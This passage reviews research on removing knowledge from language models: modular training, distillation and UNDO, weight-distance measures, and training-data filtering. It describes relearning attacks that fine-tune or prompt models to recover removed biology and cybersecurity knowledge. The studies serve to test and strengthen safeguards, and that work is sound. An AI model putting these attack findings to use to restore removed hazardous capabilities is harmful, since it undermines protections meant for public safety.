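SGTM and GRAM require only modest extra compute. SGTM needed about 6% more to reach the same general loss on Wikipedia, and GRAM's modules add at most 10% to the active MLP weights. One GRAM training run yields versions of the model with and without each topic, whereas filtering needed five runs to produce the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared. They warn that building GRAM into a company's training system would still take considerable work, and that nobody knows whether the separation would last through the later training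 that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

If the weights are public, developers have to delete the chosen part, not just switch it off. Ghosal and colleagues switched sinks off in their experiments, but anyone with the weights and the rule that assigns sinks could switch them on again. Zeroing one article's 100 sinks would remove only about one sink from any other article, but deleting 100 articles this way would zero about 72% of the sinks in every layer.

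Overlap between topics is harder to fix. Much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, which the model learns from ordinary text and stores in the shared weights. A developer can store more of that biology in the removable part, but deleting that part then also removes knowledge that has harmless uses.

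## Why does a model rebuilt from fresh weights relearn slowly?

Fresh weights contain no information about the forgotten material, so an attacker has to teach it to the model rather than restore it. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two models that gave the same outputs but started from different weights.

### Same outputs, different starting weights

Most unlearning methods can only approximate how a model never trained on the forget set would behave. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and used it as the target. They first trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They then trained a second model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on only the English.

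Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text. In this form of distillation, the oracle is the teacher and the copying model is the student. The loss was the KL divergence:

KL = Σ_j p_j · log(p_j / q_j)

Here p_j and q_j are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token j as the next token. The loss is zero when the two distributions match. A second student started from random weights and was trained in the same way to match the same oracle. The loss fell close to zero for both students, so both predicted Korean text about as poorly as the oracle did.

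Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the one that worked best for the attacker at each point. The student that had previously learned Korean relearned it much faster than the other two models learned it. The student built from random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle.

The result was the same in arithmetic. A model with 300 million weights had learned all four operations, while its oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. After copying the oracle, the first model relearned multiplication and division quickly, but a student that started from random weights did not.

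A model's outputs therefore don't determine how much training it takes to bring its knowledge back. The two students had the same design, the same teacher and nearly the same predictions, and differed mainly in their starting weights. Published unlearning methods differ in far more ways, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. The experiment also shows a weakness of any unlearning loss that measures only outputs, because one student's knowledge was still easy to recover even though its outputs were almost perfect.

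The bilingual student had done more training in total, so it might have been quicker to learn any new language. Fine-tuning both students on a third language would show how much of the head start was specific to Korean. Korean also made up half of the original training text, so it is a much broader target than a list of facts. But Kodama and colleagues found something similar in their tiny networks, where distilled copies never recovered an erased bracket from training on the other brackets.

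### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. They applied GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which evens out a model's predictions on forget text), then trained a randomly initialised model to copy the result. The copies relearned more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the forget set.

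The Canberra example suggests why. One part of the network still added 5 to the answer's score and another subtracted 4, but a student that starts from random weights is trained to match only the total of 1. Its loss is just as low if it learns a score of 1 directly, and nothing in the training favors learning to add 5 and then subtract 4.

The same reasoning implies that any knowledge still visible in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student. In the arithmetic test, RMU had both the worst teacher and the worst student. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction.

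This approach needs much less labelling than filtering the training data does. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the copying step used unlabelled text. The drawback is that it requires training a whole model again.

### Damaging only part of the weights

UNDO is a cheaper compromise. Instead of starting from new weights, the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model, and copying the teacher repairs it. The damage follows a formula:

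θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is the kind of random noise researchers use to initialise a new network, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. Nothing changes when α is 0, and the result is a new random network when α and β are both 1.

Take a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.30, with the settings that Lee and colleagues used for their main comparison, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1:

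0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.30) = 0.20 − 0.018 = 0.182

Lee and colleagues found that α, which sets how much the weights shrink, mattered much more than β, which scales the noise, and that shrinking alone could also work. This is a little surprising, because shrinking destroys no information. Anyone who knew α could divide every weight by 1 − α and get the unlearned model back exactly. The protection must come largely from the repair. It starts from a broken model, so it changes the weights a great deal, and it never trains the model to produce the forgotten material.

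To measure the trade-off, they compared UNDO's results after a relearning attack with those of two other models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forgotten task after the attack. A robustness of 0 means UNDO did no better than ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it did as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement.

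At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. For a developer who has already trained the model, that saves 20–40% of a second training run. The comparison counts training steps, so it leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher alongside the student. The saving is bigger for companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones, since they could unlearn first and get much of the protection from the distillation they were going to do anyway.

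### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

The results were less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 20 times as many weights as their Korean model. They could damage it only lightly, because they couldn't repair heavier damage:

| α (with no added noise) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
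| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the smaller models, general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, so the experiments used 0.25 instead. UNDO still slowed relearning for RMU and MaxEnt, on both biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and they repaired it with 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. If the larger model also needed 35%, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale, so the evidence that UNDO can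 match filtering comes only from models with 100 and 300 million weights.

### Is distance from the old weights the cause?

A new random network is far from the original, and a larger α also moves the weights further, so distance itself may provide the protection. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) tested this in image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set.

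In one study, researchers working mainly with the CIFAR-10 photographs tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Unusual pictures make a better test because a network recognises a typical airplane whether or not it has seen that particular photograph. After unlearning with several common methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other pictures raised it to nearly 100%. A network retrained from fresh weights without the 500 pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

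The networks that resisted best had generally moved furthest from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖

They also looked at what lies between the two sets of weights. Linear mode connectivity is a test that mixes two networks in varying proportions,

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_unlearned

and measures accuracy as t goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high the whole way, the networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in the middle, there is a barrier between them. The retrained network had a barrier between it and the original. SCRUB, which was easy to reverse, did not.

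Siddiqui and colleagues then built methods on each idea. One method, which trained the network to create a barrier, produced a larger barrier than the others but kept the weights fairly close to the original. It resisted relearning less well than the methods that increased distance from the original weights, so the researchers concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor of resistance.

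One of the distance methods, which is close to UNDO, adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. After one epoch of fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5%, and the attack raised it only to 61%. Fine-tuning with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, had produced no forgetting after one epoch and took 100 epochs to reach a similar level. The attack then raised accuracy from 42% to 66%. The more robust networks were also less accurate on new pictures (about 90% for the noise method after the attack, against 93% for weight decay). Another distance method lost its resistance to the attack when Siddiqui and colleagues moved to a network about twice the size without adjusting the settings.

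These results link distance to robustness, but distance can't be the whole cause. Consider a network whose output is the product of its two weights. The output is 6 with weights (2, 3) and with weights (−2, −3), so the two networks compute the same function. Yet the two settings are 7.2 apart, and there is a barrier between them, because the weights halfway are (0, 0) and the output there is 0.

### The same test in language models

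Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added random noise to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, which moved the weights about as far from their starting values as a strong unlearning method had. The model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Relearning didn't raise that score, so the model looked robust by some measures, but the noise had removed almost nothing for it to relearn.

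They also unlearned TOFU's invented authors from a Llama model with a billion weights. The table shows extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of the correct answer before it can complete the rest. The figures after relearning are averages over three attacks, one that trained on the retain set, one on the forget set, and one on both.

| Method | Distance from original | After unlearning | After relearning | Usefulness before attack |
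|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | – | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.596 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.561 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.086 | 0.279 | 0.199 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.486 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.384 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but RMU's score rose more than three times as much. Selective pruning moved the weights about 160 times as far as NPO, yet its score rose only somewhat less than NPO's. The first row shows a model never trained on the forget set. Even the attack that trained directly on the forget set raised that model's score only from 0.064 to 0.081. An attack this short can hardly teach the forget set to a model that doesn't already know it, so the much larger rises in other rows are mostly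 recovered knowledge.

Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights moved. When a model trains on a text, the update to a weight is proportional to the activity of the input that the weight reads. If that input is silent on retain text, training on retain text can't change the weight, and an edit made there survives. They score each weight W by how active its input is on forget text (x_f) and retain text (x_r):

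F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f

Then they compare these scores with D, the squared change that unlearning made to each weight:

alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

A high value means that unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter for the forget set. The paper's own method, forget–retain pruning, sets these weights to zero.

Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount regained was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the alignment gap. (A perfect predictor of robustness would score −1.) Without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10, while the one for the gap stayed at −0.74. This is good evidence against distance as a general explanation, but weaker evidence for the alignment gap. The 24 remaining models came from only four methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap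 separates pruning from the other methods far better than it ranks those methods. The pruned models also lost a good deal of general ability.

Adding noise made Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers forget, but it left Qwen's knowledge nearly intact. One difference is that the classifiers went through repair training without the forgotten pictures, a step UNDO also includes. Moving the weights may therefore help mainly when it damages the old mechanism so badly that training has to build a new one. The distance the weights move would then be a by-product of the rebuilding, which would explain why it predicts robustness in some comparisons but not in others.

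The attack data also affected recovery in the image classifiers. When Siddiqui and colleagues used new photographs in place of the retain set, less of the forgotten material came back, especially when the attacker had few or none of the forgotten pictures. Retraining on the original data seems to move the network back towards its old state in a way that similar data does not.

### Never learning the material

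A model that never learns the material has no old state to return to. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main training data. A more selective version used a small classifier to recheck some of those documents. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, with no loss of ability observed on other subjects.

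They attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, using both full and low-rank fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid representation rerouting (RR), the main method they used for comparison. One would expect this if RR had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

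WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, well above chance. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models by scoring each answer without showing the options together. One attack, which disturbed the models' activations, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores when the options weren't shown together, so it may have improved their test-taking more than their knowledge. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, scoring just above 50% on the standard test, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a leading model.

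Filtering whole documents lets some material through. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English web pages, although its developers had tried to train it on English only. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case and filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Filtering out medical tokens left a model with 1.8 billion weights as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents left it only as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Models filtered by token scored around chance on two medical exams and withstood roughly ten times as much fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

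### An ignorant model can still be taught

Filtering removes knowledge from the model but not its ability to learn from text. An attacker with the right texts can use that ability just as the developer did. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 training steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

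An attacker can use some of the facts, or unrelated text, to bring back knowledge hidden in a model, but has to supply the facts if the model never learned them. O'Brien and colleagues think supplying them could be the real bottleneck. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating WMDP and its datasets, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

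Teaching a subject to a model with no knowledge of it took about 0.1 million tokens for medicine in Glarou and Jaggi's study and about 90 million for biology in Shilov and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, filters and texts, and some of the fast learning in Glarou and Jaggi's study was probably the model adjusting to the style of medical papers.

Larger models don't seem harder to teach. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the filtered model needed 130,000 tokens when it had 113 million weights and 100,000 when it had about a billion. Relative to the pretraining data, the amount fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. If the trend continues, the compute needed to train a model will grow much faster than the compute needed to undo the filter.

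An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding RR made the models much worse at using such passages, so filtering and RR complement each other. But no combination they tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

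Some models relearn even more slowly than one that never saw the material. Glarou and Jaggi achieved this with gradient ascent during pretraining, which made their largest model about nine times as hard to teach as token filtering did. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar effect in image generators trained on handwritten digits. After 50 steps of relearning on 20 examples, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten category than a retrained model did. But among models trained on photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one.

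If a model relearns a subject more slowly than a model that knows nothing about it, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The slower relearning suggests an obstacle to learning, like the one TAR seems to create.
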